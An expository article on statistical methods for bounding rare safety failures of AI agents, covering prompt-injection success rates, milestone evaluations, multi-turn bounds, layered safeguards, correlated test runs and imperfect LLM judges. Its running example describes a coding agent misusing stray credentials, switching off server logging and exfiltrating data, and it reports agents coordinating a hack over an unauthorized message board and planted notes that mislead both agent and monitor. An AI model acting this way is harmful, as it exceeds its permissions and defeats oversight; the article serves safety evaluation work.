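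In February 2026 Anthropic published success rates for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards. By the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. If the attempts on the graphical interface had been independent, each with a 17.8% chance, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%, and at least one of 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. They clearly weren't independent, probably because some attacks or targets were much harder than others, so the single-attempt rate wasn't enough to calculate the rate for 200.

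Serious harms also tend to take several steps, which makes each try less likely to succeed. Suppose the coding agent could steal customer data by finding a stray key, using it to log in to a database server, switching off the server's logging and copying the data to an outside machine. The company wants to know how likely the agent is to complete all four steps at least once in a year, but complete thefts may be too rare to observe in tests.

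### Milestone evaluations

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to test for such tasks in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The tester divides the task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. For each milestone, the tester prepares the state the agent would be in after passing all the earlier ones, and runs the agent several times from there. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, write the combined estimate as

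P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁),

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability of passing the second milestone after passing the first.

If the agent passes each of four steps 1 time in 10, it completes the task 1 time in 10,000. Of 100 runs of the whole task, about ten would reach the second step and one would reach the third, so they would provide almost no data on the last two steps. A hundred runs from each prepared state would produce about ten successes at every step. Højmark and colleagues prove that, when the milestones are necessary, the product of the estimated step success rates has no more variance than an estimate from runs of the whole task with the same number of samples. The method resembles multilevel splitting, except that Phuong and colleagues prepared the starting states from a human-written solution.

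Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra on a task called "Implement paper", and each model failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. They reported, with a 97.5% degree of belief, that the probability of success in one complete trial was below 1 in 2,700. They calculated this bound from a uniform prior on each milestone's success probability.

The same forty failures also support a limit with 97.5% confidence. If every milestone has success probability p, the chance of forty failures is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls to 2.5% at p = 8.8%. The agent would then pass all four milestones in a row with probability 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600, and unequal probabilities that are just as compatible with the record give a smaller product. Forty failures in complete trials would show only, at the same confidence, that a trial succeeds less than 8.8% of the time. The milestone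 method gives a much lower limit because it multiplies small probabilities, so the limit is valid only if the tester is justified in multiplying them.

### What a failed attempt erases

A campaign can include several trials, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that its risk depends heavily on what the agent loses when it fails. They count each try at a milestone as one attempt, so a trial that fails at the third milestone uses three attempts.

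Suppose any failure sends the agent back to the beginning. It then needs four successes in a row to complete four steps within B attempts. Such a run can end at any attempt from 4 to B, which gives B − 3 possible positions. A run at each position has probability p⁴, so the campaign succeeds with probability at most (B − 3)p⁴, or about Bp⁴.

Now suppose the agent keeps every step it has passed. The four successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts, in B(B − 1)(B − 2)(B − 3)/24 possible ways. Each again contributes p⁴, so the probability is about (Bp)⁴/24 when Bp is small. If the agent instead saves its progress at a checkpoint, the probability falls between those of the two cases.

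| What a failure erases | Possible positions of the successes | With B = 100 | Effect of doubling a large B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | B − 3 | 97 | risk × 2 |
| Progress since a checkpoint after step two | (B − 2)(B − 3)/2 | 4,753 | risk × 4 |
| Nothing | B(B − 1)(B − 2)(B − 3)/24 | 3,921,225 | risk × 16 |

With p = 1 in 1,000 and 100 attempts, the risk is about 1 in 10 billion if each failure erases all progress and about 4 in a million if failures erase none.

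The amount of testing needed differs just as much. When failures erase everything, a campaign 10,000 times longer requires p to be only ten times lower, because the risk grows with p⁴, but when they erase nothing, p has to fall in proportion to the length of the campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that a tester must see about 1,200 failures and no successes with a full reset, or about 16 million with no reset, to conclude at 97.5% confidence that a million attempts succeed with probability at most 1 in 10,000. These figures exclude the work of preparing the starting states.

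Checkpoints also affect which steps are worth testing. Suppose p is 1% and the agent can make 10,000 attempts. A step alone between two checkpoints takes about 100 attempts, so the agent will almost certainly pass it, and testing it adds almost nothing to the safety case. Three steps without a checkpoint between them take about a million attempts and remain an obstacle. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, as the risks become small, the plan that needs the fewest tests divides them equally among the steps that are still obstacles and gives the rest a share that approaches zero. If the steps between two checkpoints are likely to take about as many attempts as the agent can make, they need some tests, but fewer than steps that are clearly obstacles.

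Steps that always succeed matter too, because a later failure wastes the attempts the agent used on them. In an example with six steps, three of them certain to succeed, accounting for this reduced the number of failures needed to cover 100 attempts from 78 to 63.

### Reanalysing a clean record

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their results to the record of ten failures at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts a campaign may contain before its success probability could exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. With a full reset, the condition is (B − 3) × 0.0881⁴ ≤ 0.01, which allows 169 attempts. This formula slightly overstates the risk, and a computer search over all milestone probabilities compatible with the record raised the limit to 185 attempts. Measured in complete trials, the limit is 166, which is similar because most trials would end at the first step and use a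 single attempt.

If the agent keeps its progress, the same record covers only 10 attempts. At p = 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in 10 attempts and just over 1% in 11.

The number of attempts covered also depends strongly on the size of the record.

| Failures, with no successes | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, progress kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 at each of 4 milestones | 15 | 6 |
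| 10 at each of 4 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 at each of 4 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 at each of 4 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 10 at each of 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 at each of 6 | 222,455 | 31 |

The last two rows are a reason for caution about full-reset results. A tester can get a much stronger result by dividing the task more finely, but each extra milestone adds the claim that the agent can't skip that step and must repeat it after a failure.

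A full reset is an optimistic assumption for the coding agent. The company's tests start every session afresh, but within a session, the agent keeps the key it found even if a login fails. In real repositories, an agent can also leave files for a later session. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a hack over several days through an unauthorized shared message board. Agents that can write to each other may keep their progress even if every session starts afresh. Unless the company can show that failures erase progress, it should use the column on the right. It can also make the agent lose more progress when it fails, for example by replacing keys often and rebuilding the agent's machine after each session.

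Clean records on tasks like these are also becoming harder to get. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated cyberattacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. AISI reports that by May 2026, a version of Claude Mythos Preview had finished all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts. If every step were equally hard and allowed only one try, an agent would need to pass each step 98.4% of the time to finish 60% of its attempts. At 90% per step, it would finish only 3%, so a modest improvement per step can take an agent from rarely finishing to finishing regularly.

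The plan for clean records gives no result once the agent passes any milestone in the tests. The formulas for campaign risk still hold, but the tester needs another way to bound the milestone probabilities. AISI also found that results kept improving as the token budget grew, by up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A claim about a multi-step task should therefore state how many tokens and attempts it covers.

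### Hidden causes and other routes

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state when their bounds apply to a deployed agent. The agent must pass the milestones in order, without skipping one or finding another route, and must lose at least as much progress after a failure as the reset rule specifies. Every attempt must count towards the budget. Whatever has happened before, the probability that the next attempt at a milestone succeeds must be no higher than the probability that applied in the tests. The agent may remember earlier attempts, change its approach or take advice from a user, as long as none of this raises the probability above that limit.

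An average success rate below the cap isn't enough, as their two-milestone example shows. Suppose a single filter is meant to stop the agent from logging in to the database server and from copying its data. The filter is down on 1% of days. The agent succeeds at both steps on those days and at neither on other days. A tester who tries each step on separate, randomly chosen days will correctly measure a success rate of 1% for each. If the agent keeps its progress, the formula gives a two-attempt campaign a risk of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But if both attempts fall on the same day, the real risk is 1 in 100. The cap doesn't hold because, once the agent has logged in, the next step is certain to succeed.

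More tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem, since both measured rates are right. With four steps, the formula would give 1 in 100 million and the true risk would still be 1 in 100. If nothing is known about shared causes, ten failed attempts at each of four milestones support an upper limit of only about 9% on the agent's chance of success in one complete trial, no better than forty failed complete trials would. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that backup components in engineering likewise add nothing to what testers can claim if the components may fail together. A tester can look for shared causes by starting the later steps only from sessions in which the agent passed the earlier ones by itself, on the same day and the same machine. But if the agent rarely passes the earlier steps, there will be few such sessions.

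Alternative routes cause a different error, which Højmark and colleagues measured. They built ten tasks, mostly from a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, in which each step depended on the result of the one before. They ran GPT-4o, and GPT-3.5 Turbo on the easier tasks, 100 times from start to finish and 100 times at each milestone. When they counted a complete run as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order, the measured success rate lay outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval for only one task.

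They then counted any run with the right final answer. By this count, the measured rate lay outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the milestone method consistently underestimated it, because the agents had reached the answer in ways that the list of milestones left out. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error for a safety claim, and these occurred even though the tasks were chosen to suit the method. Realistic work has more routes. An agent debugging a large program can often start with any of several faults, and a data thief might find a server that needs no key. If the company can list several routes, it can bound the risk of each and add the bounds together, but the total leaves out any routes nobody thought of.

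Højmark and colleagues also tested a method that Phuong and colleagues used when an agent couldn't pass a milestone. At each step, a human expert goes down a list of the agent's possible next actions, most probable first, and picks the first that seems to make progress. If the expert picks number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated success probability by 1/(i(i + 1)). That factor is at most 1/2, even if almost every action on the list would have worked. An agent that was nearly certain to complete ten easy steps would get an estimate of at most 1 in 1,024. In the experiments, the method underestimated success on every task, and its estimates had little relation to the real rates. The method is a form of importance sampling with the wrong weights, so a low score is not evidence that the agent can't do the task.

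### Turns of a conversation

The milestone method multiplies probabilities because the agent has to succeed at every step to cause harm. In a conversation, a single harmful reply is enough, so the model has to remain safe at every turn. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) combines limits on single turns into a limit for the whole conversation. Let q be the lowest probability that the next turn is safe, taken over every safe state of the conversation and every message the attacker may send. Then k turns are all safe with probability at least qᵏ.

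The proof multiplies the probabilities that each turn is safe, given that the earlier turns were safe. It holds against an attacker who reacts to every reply because q is defined for the worst state. An average over typical conversations would not give this guarantee, for the same reason that an average success rate doesn't limit an attack campaign's overall chance of success.

Even with a valid q, the bound weakens quickly. With q = 0.95, it guarantees safety with probability 0.60 over 10 turns, 0.36 over 20 and 0.08 over 50. For the coding agent to stay below 1 violation in 1,000 sessions of 200 steps, each step could fail with probability at most about 1 in 200,000. Showing that at 95% confidence takes about 599,000 steps without a violation, the equivalent of 2,995 full sessions. The separate steps would also have to start from the worst state, which the tester doesn't know. Testing complete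 sessions, or sampling whole conversations as Wang and colleagues did, is simpler and doesn't require starting from the worst state.

Liu and colleagues try to improve on qᵏ in two ways. One uses a property they call safety persistence, which means that from any safe state, with probability at least r, the next state is also safe and keeps most of its distance from the unsafe region. This gives a bound of rᵏ, which can't be higher than qᵏ, because a conversation that stays safe and also keeps its distance with probability at least r must stay safe with at least that probability. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe rᵏ as an improvement whenever r is larger than q. For the open model LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, they estimate r at 0.79 and q at 0.78, but r can only come out larger because of estimation error.

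The other improvement sorts the states of a conversation into clusters and uses separate limits for staying in a cluster and for moving to another. This raised the bound for GPT-4o over five turns from 44% to 55%. In tests with scripted, gradually escalating requests, the model stayed safe in 78% of conversations. The formal guarantee covers only an attacker who changes at most five characters of a reference message at each turn, so it doesn't apply to someone who rewords the request. Liu and colleagues also took only 100 samples per cluster. Even if every state in a cluster were equally safe, 100 safe samples out of 100 would support a safety rate of 97% per turn at 95% confidence, and so at most about 55% over 20 turns.

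### Separate safety layers

Developers also combine guarantees from different safeguards. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent needs three safeguards. The first checks the agent's plan against the user's instructions and the applicable policies. The second checks that the agent is working in an environment it was approved for, and the third controls its actions as it carries them out. Each deals with a different kind of failure, so the system is safe only if all three work.

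In this arrangement the failure rates add up. If each layer fails in at most 1 session in 3,000, at least one of the three fails in at most 1 session in 1,000, whether or not the failures are independent. To support that total at 95% confidence by testing the layers separately, the company would need about 12,300 clean tests of each layer, compared with 2,995 clean sessions of the whole system. Separate tests may still be worthwhile if the company expects to replace one layer and keep the others.

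Bensalem and colleagues give a second, supposedly tighter bound, which adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together, but it is not valid in general. Suppose the only failures come from one fault that disables all three layers in 1% of sessions. The simple sum guarantees that at least 97% of sessions are safe. Each of the three pairs fails together in 1% of sessions, so the second bound comes to 100%, but only 99% are safe. Adding back just two of the three pairs avoids the error and gives 99%. The error matters because, as Bensalem and colleagues note, several layers may rely on the same language model, and one misleading prompt could then defeat them all.

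They also give an exact formula, which multiplies the probability that the first layer works, the probability that the second works given that the first has, and the probability that the third works given that both others have. To use it, the company has to measure each later layer's success rate on the cases that the earlier layers let through, rather than on the layer's own test set.

Many safeguards are backups, so harm occurs only if all of them fail. Multiplying their separate failure rates understates the risk if the failures tend to coincide. Suppose the agent tries to use a stray credential in 1% of sessions, and a monitor misses 1% of the attempts in its test set. The product is 1 in 10,000, which is correct only if the monitor also misses 1% of the attempts that this agent really makes. If the same planted instruction misleads both the agent and the monitor, the monitor might miss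 every attempt, and the failure rate would be 1 in 100. When any single failure causes harm, failures that coincide reduce the total risk instead, so the simple sum of the rates is still a valid, cautious estimate.

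## Dependent runs and faulty scoring

Failures can coincide between test runs as well as between safeguards. The formulas for clean runs assume that sessions fail independently, but repeating the same few tasks breaks this assumption. They also assume that every verdict is right, although the judge reading the logs is often another language model. Either problem can make a correct formula give a false bound, and neither can be detected from the total counts of runs and violations.

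### Many runs on few tasks

Test environments take work to build, so suppose the company picks only 100 of its 12,000 tickets at random, runs 50 sessions on each and sees no violation. If those 5,000 sessions were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability would be 0.06%. But an agent that always misuses a credential on 2 tickets in 1,000, and never on the rest, has a failure probability of 0.2%, more than three times that limit. It has an 82% chance of passing all 5,000 sessions, because that is the chance that the 100 tickets include none of the ones it fails on. If the company drew a ticket at random for each session instead, the agent's chance of passing them all would be about 1 in 22,000.

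The usual measure of this dependence is the intraclass correlation ρ. Let pᵢ be the agent's failure probability on task i, and p the average over all tasks. Then

ρ = Var(pᵢ) / (p(1 − p)).

If the agent is equally likely to fail on every task, ρ is 0. If it always fails on some tasks and never on the others, ρ is 1. With m runs per task, each run shares its task with m − 1 others, and the variance of the observed failure rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what independent runs would give. So n runs are worth about

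n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, the company's 5,000 sessions are worth 5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 463. Ten times as many sessions on the same 100 tickets would be worth only 496, and no number of repeats can take the total past 100/ρ = 500.

A correlation of 0.2 is low compared with published agent tests. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times on each question of two benchmarks. They found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and from about 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval. One formula in their paper divides by the total number of runs, as if all were independent. For GPT-4o on the 53 easiest GAIA questions, that formula would give a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. They report 8.7 points, which is consistent with a sample size of 53 questions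 rather than 3,392 runs.

These correlations are for right answers, and violations may be correlated differently. If one repository in ten contains a stray key and the agent uses it in 1% of sessions there, ρ is only 0.009, and the correlation between 50 runs of the same task weakens the evidence only a little. For the agent that always fails on a few tickets, ρ is 1. The company can't tell from a clean record which kind of agent it has, because without any violations the results don't vary and ρ can't be estimated.

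The company can avoid the problem by treating each task as a single observation and counting it as a violation if any of its runs contains one. The resulting bound holds however correlated the runs of a task are. For 100 clean tasks it is 2.95%, no matter how many times the company ran each one. To support a limit of 0.1%, the company needs 2,995 separately drawn tickets with one session each, which is the same number of sessions as before. This is feasible because it has 12,000 tickets on file. It is much harder with hand-built tasks, since 30 clean tasks can't support a limit below 9.5%.

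For a fixed number of runs, using more tasks lowers the standard error more than repeating the same tasks, even when ρ is moderate. Mustahsan and colleagues split the variance of an average score into a part that shrinks only with the number of tasks and a part that shrinks with the total number of runs. In their example of 400 runs, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. The example assumes a ρ of about 0.83, higher than any they measured, but the reduction is still 57% when ρ is 0.2.

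### Claims about these tasks and claims about all tasks

All 5,000 sessions count if the company only wants to describe the agent's behavior on those 100 tickets. The tickets are then fixed, so chance in how they were drawn no longer matters. For a given average failure rate, differences between tickets can only make a clean record less likely, so the limit of 0.06% is valid.

| Claim, after 50 clean sessions on each of 100 tickets | 95% upper limit |
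|---|---|
| Average failure probability on these 100 tickets | 0.06% |
| Failure probability over all tickets, if ρ = 0.2 (approximate) | 0.64% |
| Failure probability over all tickets, for any ρ | 2.95% |

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on this distinction, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3). Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential questions of a similar kind "generalized accuracy". They compared ways of estimating both for 22 frontier models on three benchmarks.

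Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different intervals, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work. A common method averages the scores and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. This gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they allow for the choice of questions. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population of questions.

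Keller and colleagues also recommend generalized linear mixed models, in which the odds of a right answer depend on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty. The difficulties are drawn from a common distribution, usually a bell curve. Fitting all the data at once gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those of the simpler methods, often with narrower intervals. This approach also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, the tested language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, they were more consistent on each question, but their accuracy varied more between questions.

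The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, which NIST says evaluators can partly check. Those assumptions matter more when estimating rare violations than when estimating accuracy. A bell curve may describe the difficulty of exam questions well and still give almost no weight to the two tickets in 1,000 on which the agent always fails. If the data contained no violations, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the assumed curve. The coding agent's claim is about the whole population of tickets, so the company is safer running one session per ticket.

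### Certificates that resample tasks

When a record does contain errors, testers can measure the effect of clustering by resampling whole tasks. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to decide how many agent runs an automatic judge may score without a person. The judge gives each run a score, and the system automatically rejects runs below a threshold as failed attempts. A certificate gives 95% confidence that at most a set share of those rejections are wrong.

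Gan and colleagues' seven collections of runs show how little information repeating a task can add. For example, 520 runs on 13 terminal tasks gave about as much information as 30 independent runs, and 512 runs on 32 web tasks gave as much as 39. On those web tasks, a standard certificate that treated runs as independent allowed the judge to reject 98% of runs automatically, with an error budget of 20%. Gan and colleagues then drew 3,000 sets of 32 tasks with replacement. The error rate exceeded the budget in 17.5% of the draws, more than the 5% the certificate allowed.

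Their own method uses such draws to choose the threshold. It accepts a threshold only if the error stays within budget in nearly all draws, with a correction for trying 40 thresholds. In simulations where the true error rate was known, the guarantee failed in at most 1% of trials, with as few as 20 tasks. On separate tasks with a 10% budget, the realized error never exceeded 3.7%.

The evidence against the standard certificate is weaker than it looks from the 17.5%. It comes from one collection, and the audit resembles the criterion the new method uses to choose thresholds, so the new method was bound to do well on it. Gan and colleagues also report that the standard certificate's guarantee held in their simulations, including three designed to break it.

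Methods with exact guarantees for clustered data certified nothing on any of the seven collections. With 40 thresholds and a 10% budget, an exact test that uses one run per task needs at least 64 automatically rejected tasks without an error, and most of the collections had fewer than 64 tasks. One set of 382 code-repair tasks was large enough, but success depended on a hidden test suite whose results never appeared in the logs, so no judge could tell good runs from bad. Four of six frontier-judge configurations also certified nothing. GPT-5.6-sol could take over 70% of the scoring on one web collection but none on the tool-use collection.

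Resampling is also unreliable when a record contains no errors, because every resampled record is then clean too and the method will certify any budget, however small the sample. This may explain why it nominally certified 62% of a collection with 21 runs on seven tasks. Gan and colleagues decline to use that result because the collection has fewer than 20 tasks. For a coding agent with no observed violations, the company needs the exact bound on tasks.

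### Missed violations and false alarms

So far every verdict has been correct. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the probability that it flags a run with a violation, and f the probability that it flags a clean run. Flagged runs come from both groups, so the flagged rate is

q = s p + f (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is using an imperfect test.

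If the judge gives no false alarms, the correction is just q/s. For a judge that catches 80% of violations, an upper limit of 0.1% on flagged runs becomes 0.1%/0.8 = 0.125% on true violations, which is above the tolerated rate of 0.1%. To meet that rate, the company must show that the flagged rate is at most 0.08%, which takes 3,744 unflagged sessions instead of 2,995.

False alarms make it hard to tell a perfect agent from one that commits violations at the tolerated rate. With s = 80% and f = 1%, the judge flags 1% of the perfect agent's sessions and 1.079% of the other's. Telling them apart with 5% error limits takes roughly 180,000 sessions, even if the company knows s and f exactly. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in f would be larger than the difference between the two flag rates. It is far less work to have people read every flagged session, about 37 in 3,744 if the agent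 is good, and count only the violations they confirm. If the readers make no mistakes, this removes the false alarms, but it doesn't catch violations that the judge missed.

Those misses can be common. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a plain language model judge missed 44% of the safety violations detected by their scoring, which matched 125 forbidden-action rules against tool calls and service logs. At that miss rate, a 0.1% limit on flagged runs becomes a 0.18% limit on runs with violations. The coding agent's property suits a rule of this kind, since a program can compare each submitted credential with the list on the ticket. The company should keep the language model for cases the program can't recognize.

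*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) combined the two for agents doing security tests. Its 30 tasks, some of which involve reusing credentials, can only be completed by breaking the stated limits, so any run that completes one is a violation. This check found violations in 4.4% to 32.2% of runs, depending on the model. Because an agent can also break the limits and still fail the task, a judge read the remaining runs and found 331 more violations, which raised the rates to between 13% and 66%.

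In a blinded audit of 36 violations, people found none that the scorer had missed. If those 36 were a random sample of all violations, this result would support a sensitivity of at least 92%. An audit that takes most of its violations from flagged runs supports a much lower minimum, because misses can only occur in unflagged runs.

### Testing with an imperfect judge

The company rarely knows s and f and has to estimate them from runs that people have labeled. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, built a test that allows for errors in these estimates. Like the tests described earlier, it starts from the hypothesis that the system is unacceptable. A small set of human-labeled runs gives estimates of s and f, and the judge alone labels a much larger set. The test first converts the tolerated rate into a flagged rate,

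θ′ = f + (s − f)θ,

and clears the system only if the observed flagged rate is below the cutoff

θ′ − 1.645 × √[θ′(1 − θ′)/N + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/n₀].

Here N is the number of runs that only the judge labeled, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of violating and clean runs in the human-labeled set. The factor 1.645 sets the limit on false clearance at 5%. The first term under the root accounts for ordinary sampling error, and the other two account for uncertainty about s and f.

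Feng and colleagues ran simulations with a tolerated rate of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of run, and 15 of the 100 human-labeled runs contain violations. If the company knew s and f exactly, the system would pass with a corrected failure rate below 24.2%. Because the company has to estimate them, the rate must be below 20.8%. A test that used only the 100 human labels would require a failure rate below 17.9%. Using the judge therefore raises the threshold, but having to estimate s and f loses about half of the possible gain.

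A weaker judge can give the test less power than having no judge. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which a judge improves power. At a true failure rate of 15%, a judge that is right 95% of the time meets it, but one that is right 90% of the time does not. In their experiments on toxic comments and chatbot safety, false clearances stayed near the 5% limit. Prediction-powered inference, another method, often had more power, especially with poor judges. It uses the judge's labels to make the average of the human labels more precise without modeling s and f, so it reveals less about the judge's errors.

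Feng and colleagues describe their control of false clearance as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem gives the 5% limit plus approximation terms that vanish only as the sets grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for rare failures, and it fails for the coding agent. If the true failure probability is 1 in 10,000, a random set of 1,000 labeled sessions will usually contain no violations, so n₁ is zero and the company can't compute the cutoff. Even when the formula applies, their condition requires a sensitivity above 99% at a tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000, even if there are no false alarms.

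The company can instead collect violations on purpose, for instance from older agents or from sessions that engineers have altered. Suppose the judge catches 80 of 100 such violations. If the company splits the 5% error limit equally between the two estimates, it can take 71% as a lower limit on s. It then needs about 5,200 sessions without a confirmed violation to support a failure probability of at most 0.1%. This result holds only if the judge catches this agent's real violations at least as often as the collected ones.

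### Shared blind spots

That condition may not hold, because whatever misleads the agent may also mislead the judge. For example, a note in the repository that offers a test key to everyone could mislead both. If half of the agent's violations come from such notes, and the judge catches 10% of those and 80% of the rest, its sensitivity is 45%. A limit of 0.1% on the rate of flagged runs then implies a limit of 0.22% on the rate of violations, while a calibration set without such notes would give 0.125%.

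*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even if they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too.

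A judge's error rates also change with the model it assesses. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade biology answers from two models. The correction divides by s − f, which was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for Gemma 3. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but sharing one set of calibration data between them produced an estimate that it was 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The company should therefore recalibrate its judge for each version of the agent.

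Adding judges, like repeating tasks, helps less than it seems to because the results are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges by the formula for effective sample size. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time on the same comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

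These studies concern preferences and classifications, not credential misuse. If two judges each missed 20% of violations, they would both miss 4% of violations if their misses were independent, but 13% if their misses had a correlation of 0.56. Asking one judge repeatedly is even worse. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones on one benchmark.

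### Checks on the raw data

An assessor needs a table with one row per run, showing the task, date, machine, full log, judge's verdict and any human label. The assessor should first count the distinct tasks. If the company claims a limit for the whole population, the assessor can recompute it with one observation per task. A large change means the claim relied on treating repeated runs of the same task as independent.

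If there are violations, their spread across tasks is informative even when they are few. Suppose 5,000 runs on 100 tasks contain two violations, both on the same task. Independent runs would produce that coincidence only about 1% of the time. With more violations and m runs on every task, the assessor can estimate

ρ = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W),

where W is the average variance of outcomes within a task and B is m times the variance of the task averages. Simpler estimates that skip the subtraction come out too high when there are few repeats. That probably explains why Mustahsan and colleagues' figure for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64. The assessor should repeat the calculation by date and machine, because a faulty filter or a broken log can affect many different tasks on the same day.

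To check the judge, the assessor can insert known violations and known clean runs among the logs without marking them. Caldwell and colleagues require one of each for every new task, to test the program that detects success. Where a rule can detect a violation from tool calls, the assessor should run it on every log and read each log where the rule and the judge disagree. If there are several judges, the assessor can measure how often they all miss the same known violation. A rate higher than the product of their separate miss rates suggests that the judges tend to miss the same violations.

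Reading a random sample of unflagged runs also helps, but it can't replace the inserted violations when failures are rare. To show by reading alone that at most 0.1% of unflagged runs contain a violation, people would have to read 2,995 of them and find no violations, and a company that can read that many runs hardly needs a judge.

If violations are common enough to estimate, the assessor can allow for both errors together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does so for a judge that compared reviews of 82 scientific papers. It resampled the papers with replacement 10,000 times, each time drawing new error rates for the judge from its calibration results and applying the Rogan–Gladen correction. The spread of the 10,000 corrected estimates gives the interval. This kind of resampling works only if the record contains some violations.

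Finally, the assessor should look for sessions without a verdict. Gan and colleagues' comparison got a readable verdict from Claude Sonnet 5 on only 741 of 1,280 tool-use runs and left the other 539 out of its scores. In a safety test, a person should read such runs, or the company should count them as violations, like sessions with broken logs.

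## Whether test results carry over to deployment

Suppose the company has drawn 3,000 tickets at random, run one session on each, checked the judge against inserted violations and found no violations. It can claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent misuses a credential in at most 0.1% of sessions on tickets like last year's. But customers will bring their own tasks, in repositories the company has never seen. To apply the limit to those tasks, the company has to assume that the agent fails no more often in deployment than in the tests. This is the transport assumption, and milestone results depend on it as much as simple counts do. More test runs can't check it, because their tickets all come from the test distribution.

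Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe the same gap in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. If a system answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, an evaluator can predict a similar score on other questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from a standard set. They conclude that evaluations can show what a system is able to do but can never put an upper limit on it. That conclusion is too strong for a fixed agent on a stated distribution, where a clean record does give an upper limit, but it is a fair objection to carrying that limit over to deployment without further argument.

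### How far apart the distributions are

The company can still get a limit for deployment if it knows how much the two distributions differ. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of sessions. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. The sessions that contain a violation form one such set, so

deployment risk ≤ tested risk + d.

If the agent behaves the same way whenever it gets the same task in the same environment, d depends only on how often each task and environment comes up.

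Suppose 98% of customers' sessions are just like the test sessions, and 2% are of a kind the company never tested, such as moving a database to a new provider. Then d is 2%, and a tested rate of 0.1% shows only that the overall rate is at most about 2.1%. The true rate would be that high if the agent misused a credential in every database move. The test record doesn't rule this out, though it may seem far-fetched. A million more sessions like those already tested, all without misuse, would still leave the limit at about 2%.

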